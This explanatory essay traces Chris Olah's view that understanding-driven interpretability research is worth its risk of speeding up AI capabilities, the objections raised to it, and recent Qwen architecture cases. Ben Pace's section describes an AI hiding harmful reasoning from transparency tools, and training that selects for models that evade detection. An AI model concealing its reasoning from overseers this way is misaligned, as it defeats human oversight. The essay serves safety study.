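# Chris Olah's view that understanding-driven progress in machine learning is safer than blind scaling

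## What Olah has said and where

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, held in 2019 that research into the inner workings of AI models is worth doing even if it also helps people build more powerful ones. He expected that any speedup from this research would come from people designing models based on an understanding of why they work, and that the gain in safety would outweigh the harm of faster progress. The fullest account of this view was written by someone else and is several years old.

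Olah leads interpretability research at Anthropic (Fortune, 2026) and earlier worked on it at Google Brain and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits him as one of the first people to attempt a systematic research program on what happens inside neural networks.

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Nobody writes the procedure it follows. Engineers choose an architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, using a great deal of data, in whatever direction lowers the loss. In the conference talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared this with ordinary software. A programmer starts from a goal, writes source code,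 and compiles it into a binary, the file that the machine runs. Training goes from the goal to something like the binary without producing any source code.

Interpretability research studies what a trained network computes internally and how. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the network's parts to recover something like its missing source code. Its basic objects are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, which are groups of features and the weights connecting them. In one of Olah's examples, an image classifier contains a car detector. The weights leading into that detector show that it responds when an earlier window detector fires near the top of a region and a wheel detector fires near the bottom.

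People concerned with safety might hesitate over this work because interpretability findings could advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, as distinct from whether they do what people intend. Someone who learns why a network fails at a task may also learn how to make it succeed. Many safety researchers think that faster growth in capabilities leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting systems and pushes competing companies to cut corners.

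By contrast, the field now advances mostly through black-box progress, in which researchers try changes and keep what scores better without knowing why it works. "Blind scaling" means the version of this that relies mainly on adding computing power, data and parameters. Olah did not coin the term, and it fits what he has said less well than one might expect.

### The 2019 write-up

In November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) published *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people in every area. At the time, Olah led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with him, but opened it with a disclaimer that "everything here is my interpretation of what Chris believes" and might differ from Olah's actual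 views.

Olah wrote in the comments that the post was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", meaning his views in late 2019. He endorsed the post as a whole and did not go through it line by line, so the exact wording remains Hubinger's. One reader who reviewed the post about a year later valued the content but found the genre a "weird intellectual ghostwriting".

Olah credited whatever seemed new in the post to a loose community around *Distill*, an online machine learning journal he had founded to publish clear explanations and visualizations alongside conventional results. He added that not everyone in that community would agree with him, especially on safety and strategy. The bet about capabilities is a strategic judgment, so it seems right to treat it as his own view, not that of interpretability researchers generally.

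Hubinger lists four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help with safety, in Olah's order of importance:

- Auditing: developers inspect a trained model for problems before they use it, and if they find something dangerous they throw the model out and try again.
- Deliberate design: researchers build and improve models from an understanding of why they work, where today they throw techniques at benchmarks and see what sticks.
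- Feedback on process: trainers reward or penalize a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, with the risk that it learns only to look right to their tools.
- Microscope AI: people train a model to make predictions, never let it act in the world, and look inside it to find out what it has learned. (The term is Nick Cammarata's, according to Olah.)

Olah's view on capabilities concerns deliberate design, a way of building models, and "understanding-driven progress" refers to any capability gains that come from it. Auditing, by contrast, can succeed without changing how anyone builds models. Olah also hoped that deliberate design would change what researchers find normal. In an analogy of his that Hubinger reports, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see nothing to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have watched someone analyze a bridge's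 structure, they will notice when the analysis is missing. Olah wanted the whole field to move in this direction, with a large share of researchers cataloging what existing models do instead of building new ones.

At the end of the post, under the heading "Doesn't this speed up capabilities?", Hubinger's answer begins "Yes, it probably does". By his account, Olah accepts that this is a downside but is "willing to bet that the positives outweigh the negatives". Olah's main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. Deliberate design would bring both the acceleration and the safety benefit if it beat those methods, and neither otherwise.

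In this record, Olah discusses the bet in his own words only in his replies to readers, where he adds a condition that the post leaves out. He described neural architecture search and the existing style of machine learning as "formidable competitors", so far ahead that he expected interpretability to pay off in other ways well before it sped up capabilities. The bet was therefore partly a judgment about timing, and he wrote that he would be "a bit more cautious about this type of argumentation" if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities.

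In another reply, Olah said he had interviewed researchers at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to give them concrete steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do that, but that it would then also help capabilities.

### The 2021 interview

By 2021 Olah had left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, which trains large models and studies their safety. In August of that year the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, released an interview in which the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether interpretability had ever made a system work better. Olah said that it had revealed things worth worrying about, but he knew of no compelling case in which a finding had led to a better model. He said one could hope to make understanding a routine part of how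 people improve networks. He called the prospect "a double-edged sword" and said that in some ways he liked that his research had generally not made models more capable.

This is the same trade-off as in 2019, with a different emphasis. In Hubinger's account, faster progress is an acceptable downside of a better way of building models. Two years later, Olah sounds fairly content that this speedup hasn't happened. The two statements don't contradict each other, since deliberate design had not yet prevailed and the trade-off remained untested, but someone who had read only the 2019 post might have expected him to sound more disappointed.

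Wiblin also asked whether Anthropic, by training large models, would hasten the arrival of dangerous ones. Olah sympathized with the concern. He said he did not see capabilities progress as intrinsically harmful, but he worried a lot about races and about incentives to cut corners on safety. He thought how much a company contributes to a race depends on details such as whether its models are slightly smaller or slightly larger than the biggest existing ones, and whether it publishes flashy demonstrations or dry technical results.

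His main defense of Anthropic was that society was going to build large models anyway, that these models are qualitatively different from small ones, and that safety researchers without close access to them work one to three years behind. He also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce evidence strong enough to justify a drastic slowdown, and that if they can be made safe, they might do a lot to address problems like global poverty.

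Both the 2019 and 2021 arguments accept some acceleration for the sake of safety, but they rely on different benefits. In 2021 the benefit was being able to study the most advanced models at all, which would hold even if interpretability never changed how anyone designs a network.

### Scaling laws and the word "blind"

In the 2019 post, Hubinger contrasts deliberate design with trial and error and neural architecture search. He does not set understanding against scale, as short versions of Olah's view commonly do. Olah's comments mention "the present ML paradigm", which is broad enough to include scaling, but his example is of somebody who adds layers at random and tries a dozen other tweaks. Another commenter in the thread, Matthew Barnett, raises computing power as a way to gain capabilities without gaining understanding.

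Some of this is probably because Hubinger's post came out before GPT-3, a language model with more than 173 billion parameters. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its future founders worked out scaling laws for AI in 2019, and that these results helped justify the effort to train GPT-3.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power that goes into it. Olah explained it to Wiblin as a straight line on a plot where both axes are logarithmic. For model size $N$ and loss $L$, the relation has the form

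$$L(N) = aN^{-k}, \qquad \log L = \log a - k\log N,$$

where $a$ and $k$ are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by $2^{-k}$, whatever the starting point. If $k$ were 0.1, for instance, each doubling would cut the loss by about 7 percent. Researchers can therefore train a series of small models, draw the line, and predict the loss of a model that nobody has yet built.

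Olah said that he had not worked on scaling laws and was no expert on them, but he welcomed them. He thought they allowed more systematic and rigorous engineering in place of "taking shots in the dark", and he said that he felt safer in a world where people design neural networks in this more rigorous way. He had no concrete mechanism in mind by which scaling laws would prevent harm, and was describing the kind of AI development he would feel best about.

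He also saw that a developer might predict the next model's loss very well and still be surprised by what it can do, because overall loss falls smoothly as models grow but particular skills, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, can appear abruptly. Olah took this as a reason to look carefully inside large models.

"Blind scaling" is a rather poor name for what Olah was arguing against. Builders can make a model bigger without knowing what it computes. But unlike people tinkering at random, they can forecast part of the result before paying for it, and Olah counted this in scaling's favor. The phrase is defensible as shorthand for scaling without any understanding of the model's insides, but it misleads if it suggests that Olah objected to scale itself. That would be odd, since he had just helped found a company to train large models.

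### Statements since 2023

In the February 2023 talk, Olah said that interpretability could contribute to safety in many ways and chose to present one. He described the aim as being able to say that there is no situation in which a model would deliberately do some particular bad thing, which is the most ambitious form of auditing. The talk did not cover deliberate design or the question of speeding up capabilities.

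Anthropic's 2023 statement followed in March. It is a company document, so it is only indirect evidence of what Olah thinks. Anthropic calls mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet" and hopes that it will eventually allow something like a "code review" of a model, which would either find unsafe parts or give strong guarantees of safety. The company sorts its research into three areas. Interpretability falls under "alignment science", the study of whether AI systems really are aligned with what people want. Work that makes models better at tasks in general falls under capabilities, and Anthropic generally does not publish it "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". (The remaining area covers training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless.)

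The sorting is based on each project's purpose, so it doesn't settle where to put an interpretability result that turns out to improve training, which would belong in two areas at once. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem, writing that it must make every effort to avoid having safety-motivated research accelerate the deployment of dangerous technologies. In the same passage, it warns that too much caution would leave safety researchers stuck with outdated systems. This position is more guarded than the 2019 bet, although it concerns work on large models in general.

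Olah addressed publication more directly in a forum comment from about the same time. "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish," he wrote. Anthropic weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of acceleration, and sends difficult cases through a formal review for infohazards, information that could do harm by spreading. Taken at face value, his statement covers interpretability too. It is the closest he comes to revising the 2019 view, though perhaps it only applies that view one paper at a time, since he could bet that the benefits outweigh the risks overall and still hold back particular results. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has judged an interpretability finding unsafe to release.

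His most recent relevant statement is a speech at the Vatican on May 25, 2026, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). He said that AI systems are "not engineered the way a bridge or an airplane is engineered". People understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, he explained, whereas AI models are "grown". In 2019 he had used a properly analyzed bridge to illustrate the kind of machine learning he hoped to see, and in 2026 he was still contrasting AI with a bridge. He acknowledged the commercial and geopolitical pressures on every leading lab, including his own, but did not return to whether interpretability speeds up capabilities or whether that would be worth it.

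Olah does not appear to have repeated, amended or withdrawn the 2019 bet in any public statement from 2023 to 2026. Anyone who cites it as his current opinion is assuming that he hasn't changed his mind through seven years of very fast progress. The research around him has changed. On December 3, 2026, his colleague Jack Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now puts much of its effort into catching misaligned behavior that does not show up in models' written reasoning, and into tracing the causes of unwanted behavior in present systems.

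## The argument and its premises

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger presents the argument as two cases. If deliberate design beats automated search, AI advances faster, but the field also moves to a way of building models that Olah expected to help significantly with alignment. If automated search stays ahead, interpretability loses one of its benefits, but it doesn't speed up AI progress either, and developers can still use it for auditing.

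The argument needs three premises:

1. The speed-up and the change of method come together, so the field never gets one without the other.
2. The change of method is worth more than the speed-up costs.
3. Auditing helps in both cases.

Neither Olah nor Hubinger wrote this as a formula, but reconstructing one makes it easier to see what the conclusion depends on. Let $C$ be the value of auditing, $p$ the chance that deliberate design wins, $B$ the benefit of the changed method and $A$ the cost of acceleration, all in the same arbitrary units. The research is worth $C + B - A$ if deliberate design wins and $C$ if it doesn't, so its expected value is

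$$V = p(C + B - A) + (1 - p)C = C + p(B - A).$$

If, for illustration, $C = 1$, $p = 0.3$, $B = 5$ and $A = 3$, then $V = 1 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.6$. Doubling $p$ to 0.6 raises $V$ to 2.2. The chance of success, $p$, affects the size of the second term but not its sign, which depends only on whether $B$ is larger than $A$. Olah could therefore think that deliberate design was far from succeeding and still favor pursuing it.

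Now suppose the speed-up does more harm than the new method does good, with $B = 3$ and $A = 5$. The total becomes $1 - 2p$. At $p = 0.3$ the total is 0.4, which is positive only because of auditing, and it turns negative once $p$ exceeds 0.5. Someone who accepts these numbers should want interpretability to become good enough for auditing but never good enough for design.

### Speed without the change of method

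A commenter under the post pointed out a third possibility. The commenter placed machine learning researchers on a spectrum from theorists, who try to explain how models work, to experimenters, who use some theory and a lot of trial and error to score well on benchmarks. Interpretability could help the theorists explain the best current models, which would be good for safety. But the experimenters might use the same papers to rule out unpromising designs and training settings and search the rest more efficiently. They would then build stronger models that nobody understands, still largely by trial and error. The commenter wasn't sure whether this would leave the world better off.

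Here the field gets the speed-up and keeps its old method, which the first premise rules out. If $q$ is the chance of this happening, there are three cases:

| What happens | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design wins | $p$ | $C + B - A$ |
| Theory speeds up trial and error | $q$ | $C - A$ |
| Neither | $1 - p - q$ | $C$ |

The expected value is now

$$V = C + p(B - A) - qA.$$

With the original numbers this is $1.6 - 3q$, which is negative when $q$ exceeds about 0.53. Since $p$ is 0.3, the other two cases have a combined probability of 0.7, so theory would have to speed up trial and error in about three quarters of the futures where deliberate design fails.

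That threshold seems high, but it is sensitive to how the third case works. The formula counts auditing at its full value, but in the commenter's story the understanding is of last year's models. If none of it carried over to the new ones, auditing would be worth nothing in that case and the threshold would fall to 0.4. On the other hand, a few hints to experimenters would probably speed things up less than a new way of designing models. If the harm from the speedup were 1.5 instead of 3, with auditing at full value, the total would stay positive for any $q$.

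Steven Byrnes, another commenter on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, gave a different reason to doubt that speed and safety go together. He distinguished understanding what a particular trained model computes from understanding why an architecture or learning algorithm works well. He thought the first kind was great for safety, while the second did a lot for capabilities and little for safety. He also expected researchers to develop the second kind by default, and to outcompete neural architecture search by doing so. In that future, people with understanding beat automated search, as in Olah's good case, but their understanding is mostly of the second kind and $B$ is small.

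Olah said that many people expect understanding models to drive progress in improving them. Researchers learn from most experiments only whether the loss went up or down from a baseline, which is one or two bits of information. Understanding the resulting model could give them orders of magnitude more. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature forms in one specific place, so someone who wanted the model to handle curvature better might add neurons there. Olah admitted that it wasn't clear how much this helps.

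His reply explains how looking inside models could make them more capable. The first premise also requires that people who benefit from a hint found this way will keep looking inside, and his reply gives less reason to believe that.

### Why the new method might be worth the cost

Hubinger reports two reasons for valuing the change of method. One is that people who know why a system works should have a better idea of when it will fail and how to avoid those failures. Developers who work by trial and error mostly learn about a failure when they happen to test for it or a user runs into it.

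The other reason is that the field's habits would change. Olah illustrated this with his bridge analogy, in which a proper structural analysis of one bridge makes people alarmed that others lack one. He expected this effect to be large, though harder to see than the direct benefit.

The understanding doesn't have to be complete for this to work. Hubinger writes that if even partial understanding became normal, what researchers still don't know might become "glaring and concerning". A few good examples could then produce some of $B$ before deliberate design became the usual way to build anything. But this is a guess about how researchers would react. They might instead come to accept partial analyses as good enough, especially with a competitor close behind.

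Both reasons make it plausible that $B$ is positive. But the second premise requires $B$ to be larger than $A$, and the only support for this in the post is Olah's expectation that it will be.

### Whether some understanding is worse than none

Raemon, a commenter whose summary of the argument Hubinger accepted as correct, found the argument interesting but was wary of it because it was clever. Raemon imagined a world in which opaque AI could never reach general intelligence, but moderately well-understood designs could, without being reliable enough to be safe. Dangerous AI might never arrive in that world without interpretability, so interpretability would do much more than bring it forward by a few years, and $A$ would be enormous.

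Hubinger thought this world unlikely. He pointed out that evolution produced general intelligence by blind search and that black-box methods were already quite powerful. Developments in the seven years since mostly support him on this point, as AI has advanced very far with models that Olah still describes as grown.

He also offered his own analogy, in which many roads lead to AGI, some shorter than others and some easier to make safe. Transparency research, as commenters often called interpretability, opens additional roads that are easier to make safe, and these may be shorter or longer than the existing ones. If developers will take the fastest road whatever the risk, then making that road safer is a win, even if AGI arrives sooner. Hubinger guessed that transparency would raise the chance of a safe outcome, but said it was unclear by how much.

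This is a good reply to Raemon, but it depends on understanding-driven research being the fastest way to make progress. In a race, no one will choose a safer approach that takes longer. The reply also depends on interpretability research not speeding up the older approaches, which it would do if experimenters could use its findings to search faster.

Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected to the idea that the argument was clever. He wrote that in almost every field of science and engineering, people build useful things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work and combining them deliberately. Things put together at random either don't work or have unintended side effects. He thought that random assembly only seems to succeed in AI because nobody sees all the failed attempts. On this view, it is good for people to understand AI better,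 even if AGI comes sooner.

Raemon mostly shared this outlook but still gave moderate probability to a dangerous middle stage, in which people understand enough to build powerful systems but not enough to make them safe. Shah replied that better understanding directly makes people more likely to build systems that do what they want, while the middle stage is an indirect effect that requires extra assumptions about where the field currently stands. Shah gives such indirect effects much less weight.

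Shah added that if the middle stage were real, the field would reach it first and everyone would die. The best plans would then be to race ahead on understanding and hope to skip the dangerous stage, or to do the research in secret until it was complete. He took the oddness of these plans as a sign that something was wrong with the worry. His reply is not decisive, because a middle stage could be dangerous without killing everyone, and a little secrecy might then be sensible. Anthropic's practice of reviewing difficult publications case by case is a mild form of such secrecy.

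Shah's defense also depends on AI improving gradually. He said he expected his view to be a poor guide if AI instead makes a sudden jump in ability. In his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, he wrote that the debate over sudden and gradual progress is mainly about whether people will have time to react to problems and fix them. Ordinary engineering relies on having that time, because engineers learn a great deal from things that break.

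In an interview with Wiblin recorded on December 4, 2025, Shah still expected people to see problems coming. He saw some risk that methods that had worked before would stop working once AI systems became powerful enough to take over, but he thought researchers could already make progress by iterating on the underlying challenges, including interpretability. Wiblin pushed back on this optimism.

### Useful and secure

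Ben Pace replied in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that Shah's rule about engineering missed something particular to AI. AI researchers are trying to build powerful optimizers, systems that search hard for ways to reach a goal. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the system may work against them rather than just break. Olah's comparison with structural analysis involves an ordinary bridge, which doesn't act against its engineers. Pace imagined a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and waits until it can bring down itself and every other bridge in the world.

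Pace's main example is a prison where the staff get prisoners to do odd jobs. The staff begin watching office block 17 to reward good work there and punish anyone who digs a tunnel. The prisoners dig in block 18 instead, so the staff get more useful labor but are no more secure than before. Pace feared that better transparency might likewise move an AI's harmful reasoning to wherever people can't yet follow it. He noted that anyone with the model can already see every weight in a neural network, so what matters is the level at which they understand it.

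He applied this to the two cases, arguing that even if a line of research must either have no effect or make the whole field easier to understand, it doesn't follow that the research makes systems more secure. In the formula, $B$ could be close to zero for a model that is working against its developers, while $A$ stays the same. Shah, summarizing the post for his newsletter, added that developers who use transparency tools during training may select for models whose harmful reasoning the tools can't detect. Pace did say that the research under discussion mostly seemed very helpful to him, as a layman.

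Shah replied under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that developers should avoid building powerful adversaries. They could make sure AI systems are trying to do what people want, keep them from becoming too powerful, or not build them. He thought securing a hostile system much more capable than its makers should be the last resort. He accepted that this would take very low failure rates, and again made his whole reply conditional on gradual progress. Another commenter answered that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, sees most of the difficulty in avoiding powerful adversaries.

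Pace's objection also affects auditing, which is a benefit in every case according to the argument. Hubinger's post concedes part of this, saying that auditing should help with ordinary faults as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Olah's team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labeled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the change by looking inside the network, without seeing any of its errors. This is a demanding test, but a planted fault doesn't move elsewhere in the network to avoid inspection.

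Auditing also requires that people can understand advanced models. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, then harder again as their concepts became alien to people. He based the first part of this prediction on image classifiers, because stronger ones seemed to have crisper concepts than weaker ones. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, found this evidence weak because nobody had worked out in detail how the networks construct these concepts, and because a system can use simple concepts that are still hard to recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists find with the human brain. If Filan is right, $C$ may shrink just as the models become dangerous enough to need auditing.

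### Olah's condition

In the exchange with Raemon, Olah himself added a condition about timing. He thought the argument was safest while interpretability was bringing other benefits, as he believed it already had, and was not yet speeding up capabilities.

This condition adds timing to the formula. The benefits of auditing come early, and any acceleration comes later, when people know more and can still change course.

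The condition is slightly at odds with the two-case argument. If speed always came with a better method, and the better method were always worth it, an early speed-up would be good news, because deliberate design would be winning sooner than expected. Olah's caution makes more sense if he thought that the speed-up might come without a better method, that the new method might disappoint, or that auditing needed the extra time. He seems to have relied on the gap as a margin of safety in case the argument was wrong, so by his own standard, evidence that interpretability findings already make models more capable would be a reason to trust the argument less.

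## Whether interpretability findings speed up black-box progress

Olah replied to Byrnes that many people expect studying particular trained models to show researchers how to improve them. If they are right, there should be cases where someone found something inside a trained model and used it to build a better one.

In 2019 Olah had little evidence that interpretability findings sped up black-box progress. While his team was working out where InceptionV1 might need more curvature neurons, someone else got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes. Detailed feedback from one experiment is only worth having if getting it takes fewer resources than running many more experiments, and at that point it apparently didn't.

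Olah's interviews with leading researchers showed demand for interpretability. But people who want help improving their models may use it only as a debugging tool and otherwise work as before.

### Checkerboard artifacts

Olah's best early candidate for a capabilities success was a 2016 *Distill* article, written with Augustus Odena and Vincent Dumoulin, about a flaw in image-generating networks. These networks start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it, and many did this with an operation called deconvolution, which spreads each number over a patch of the larger grid. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they overlap at every second pixel, and a faint checkerboard appears in the image. The fix is to enlarge the grid by ordinary resizing and then apply a filter that treats every pixel alike. Many later image generators work this way.

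Olah found it striking that this success was less about a traditional benchmark and more about getting models to do what people intend. It is also weak evidence for his reply to Byrnes. The flaw is in the arithmetic of the operation, so one can find it with pencil and paper, without examining a trained network.

### Induction heads and H3

The next case began with a 2022 study of induction heads by Olah and other researchers at Anthropic. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their main component is attention, which scores earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and gives it a weighted mix of their information. Induction heads are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If a story has mentioned "Vera Okafor"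 once, an induction head helps the model continue "Vera" with "Okafor". The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, its ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to diagnose a rival design. State space models carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward, where attention compares every token with every other. They are therefore cheaper on long texts, but they were worse at language. Fu and colleagues tested small versions on two toy tasks. One required the model to recall the token that had followed a special marker. The other, associative recall, gave it a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then asked for the partner of "a". Existing state space models did poorly on both, so the researchers designed a layer called H3 to solve them:

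$$\mathbf{Q} \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(\mathbf{K}) \odot \mathbf{V}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{Q}$, $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are three learned projections of the input, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift part stores the last few tokens. When "2" comes right after "a", the inner multiplication passes "2" to the diagonal part, which can hold it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by $\mathbf{Q}$ outputs the "2".

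The table gives accuracy on the toy tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
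| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

The induction-heads work directly influenced Fu and colleagues, who cite it as their reason for thinking that the toy tasks matter. One of those tasks, associative recall, is an older test. Their H3 architecture closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers.

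In the headline result, H3 with two attention layers beat a transformer by one point. But the older Gated State Spaces design with two attention layers beat the transformer by 0.8 points. H3's special design therefore added only 0.2 points in the hybrid, perhaps because the attention layers were already handling recall.

Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Wache noted that the paper on Hyena, a follow-up design, also credited interpretability research. She doubted that either paper would bring powerful AI much closer or that this type of architecture would become the state of the art, but the example made her take the downsides of publishing more seriously. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that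 as far as he knew none had made it into state-of-the-art models. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to outperform hand-built structure.

They seem to have been right about H3, but its relatives have done better. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, places H3 in the line of designs that led to Mamba, a more successful state space model. Gated DeltaNet, which improves on Mamba's second version, makes up three quarters of the layers in recent models from Qwen, Alibaba's AI group. The remaining layers use attention, so the arrangement looks a lot like the H3 hybrid.

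This lineage doesn't show that the induction-heads research influenced Qwen. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, which announced the first of these models, attributes the choice of Gated DeltaNet to "systematic experiments" against other designs. Any credit the induction-heads research deserves for the result is probably small, and nobody has measured it.

### Attention sinks and gates

The clearer recent cases also come from Qwen, and they start from an oddity in transformers called an attention sink. Each layer has many attention heads, and the weights a head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1. When a head has nothing useful to look up, it still has to put the weight somewhere, so models learn to put it on a token that contributes almost nothing, usually the first.

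Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of attention with gates. A gate is a learned multiplier that can reduce a signal. The best variant put a gate with values between 0 and 1 on the output of each attention head. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.79 to 60.82. Using the same number of extra parameters to add more heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. The gate also cut the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, presumably because it could reduce a head's output when that output wasn't useful.

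Qwen adopted this gate in Qwen3-Next in September 2025. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Qwen models from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 have combined Gated DeltaNet with gated attention. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the paper a best paper award, and Alibaba Cloud quotes the selection committee as expecting the idea "to be widely adopted".

So a large family of models did adopt this change, but most of the understanding came after the search. Qiu and colleagues tried many positions and kinds of gate, found the one that scored best, and then worked out why. They tested their explanation by stopping the gates from going below 0.5. About half of the improvement in perplexity disappeared, which fits the idea that heads need to be able to switch off. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues had already linked extreme values inside transformers to heads learning to do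 nothing, and had added gates to remove those values. But they wanted to make models easier to compress, and Qiu and colleagues cite them as closely related work without presenting their own search as a product of it.

A second Qwen project went mostly in the other order. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the residual stream of four large models: two from Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. In all four models, certain fixed entries in that list were far larger than the rest for nearly every token, whatever the text.

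They suspected that these outliers had a job to do in normalization, a step that rescales the list before each layer reads it. With $d$ entries and learned weights $\lambda_i$, the usual version is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \lambda_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

One huge entry makes the denominator large, which shrinks all the other entries. If a list has four entries, all equal to 1, each comes out as 1 (ignoring the weights). If one of them is 10 instead, the other three come out at about 0.2. A network can therefore use an outlier to control the size of the other entries. The learned weights support this reading. In one model most were near 1, but the weight on the outlier entry fell as low as 0.004, which removed nearly all of the outlier after it had enlarged the denominator.

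Interventions supported it too. When the researchers capped all values in a small model at 100 or less, training broke down. They then added GatedNorm, a small gate after each normalization that acts as an explicit volume control. The outliers shrank and performance improved. In a model with about 25 billion parameters that already had gated attention, the average score over eleven benchmarks rose from 52.71 to 54.79, though well over a third of the total gain came from one math test.

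Qiu and colleagues took the idea of a gate from the earlier project, compared several kinds before choosing one, and said they had not investigated why networks need this rescaling. The work is still a fairly clear example of what Olah described in 2019, because researchers looked inside trained models, worked out what a strange feature was for, and used that to change the architecture.

The finding also reached a released model. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, August 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which LMSYS calls an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. The model widens the residual stream into four parallel branches, and each layer reads them through a gate that the team explicitly derives from GatedNorm. But the team had also been testing different ways to read the branches, and had arrived at the same kind of gate that way before merging the two lines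 of work. It might well have built much the same thing without studying the outliers.

The gate improved performance only modestly. Adding GatedNorm to several other designs lowered the loss by 0.002 to 0.005, while widening the stream alone lowered it by about 0.02 in a separate comparison. The gate seems to have mattered more for stability. At four times the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), the previous architecture's loss spiked frequently and the new one's didn't. A comparison of models that differed only in the gate confirmed that it contributed to this stability. Training runs that don't fail save money and allow more aggressive settings, so this is a real advance in capabilities, though one that is hard to quantify.

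Qwen3.8-Flash-Next roughly matches a much larger predecessor with about a ninth of the training compute. The team changed many other things at once, so it would be wrong to credit interpretability with the efficiency gain.

The case counts against the premise that acceleration comes only with a change of method. The Qwen Team took a hint from inside its models but kept working by trial and error, keeping each addition "only where it paid for itself". The team's later analysis slightly favors Olah. It traced what the four branches do and found that one carries early attention outputs across many layers while the others stay local. The team could do this because it had dropped an operation that mixes the branches, but its reason for dropping the operation was that it added little and slowed the model down.

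### Whether to publish

Most of the debate about spillover, meaning interpretability findings that make models more capable, dates from 2023, when H3 was the main example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, supported interpretability research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), but urged people to keep findings private if they could significantly advance capabilities. He wanted a network of researchers who share such findings with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He guessed that the field wasn't yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would start finding serious capability improvements "before it saves us".

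A commenter replied to Soares that secrecy does more harm than it seems to if interpretability is viewed as a set of tools, because tools get better when thousands of people use them, complain and make small repairs. The commenter preferred a world where capabilities were six months further along after five years but everyone could and did look inside their models. This is close to Olah's position, but it specifies how much acceleration the commenter would accept.

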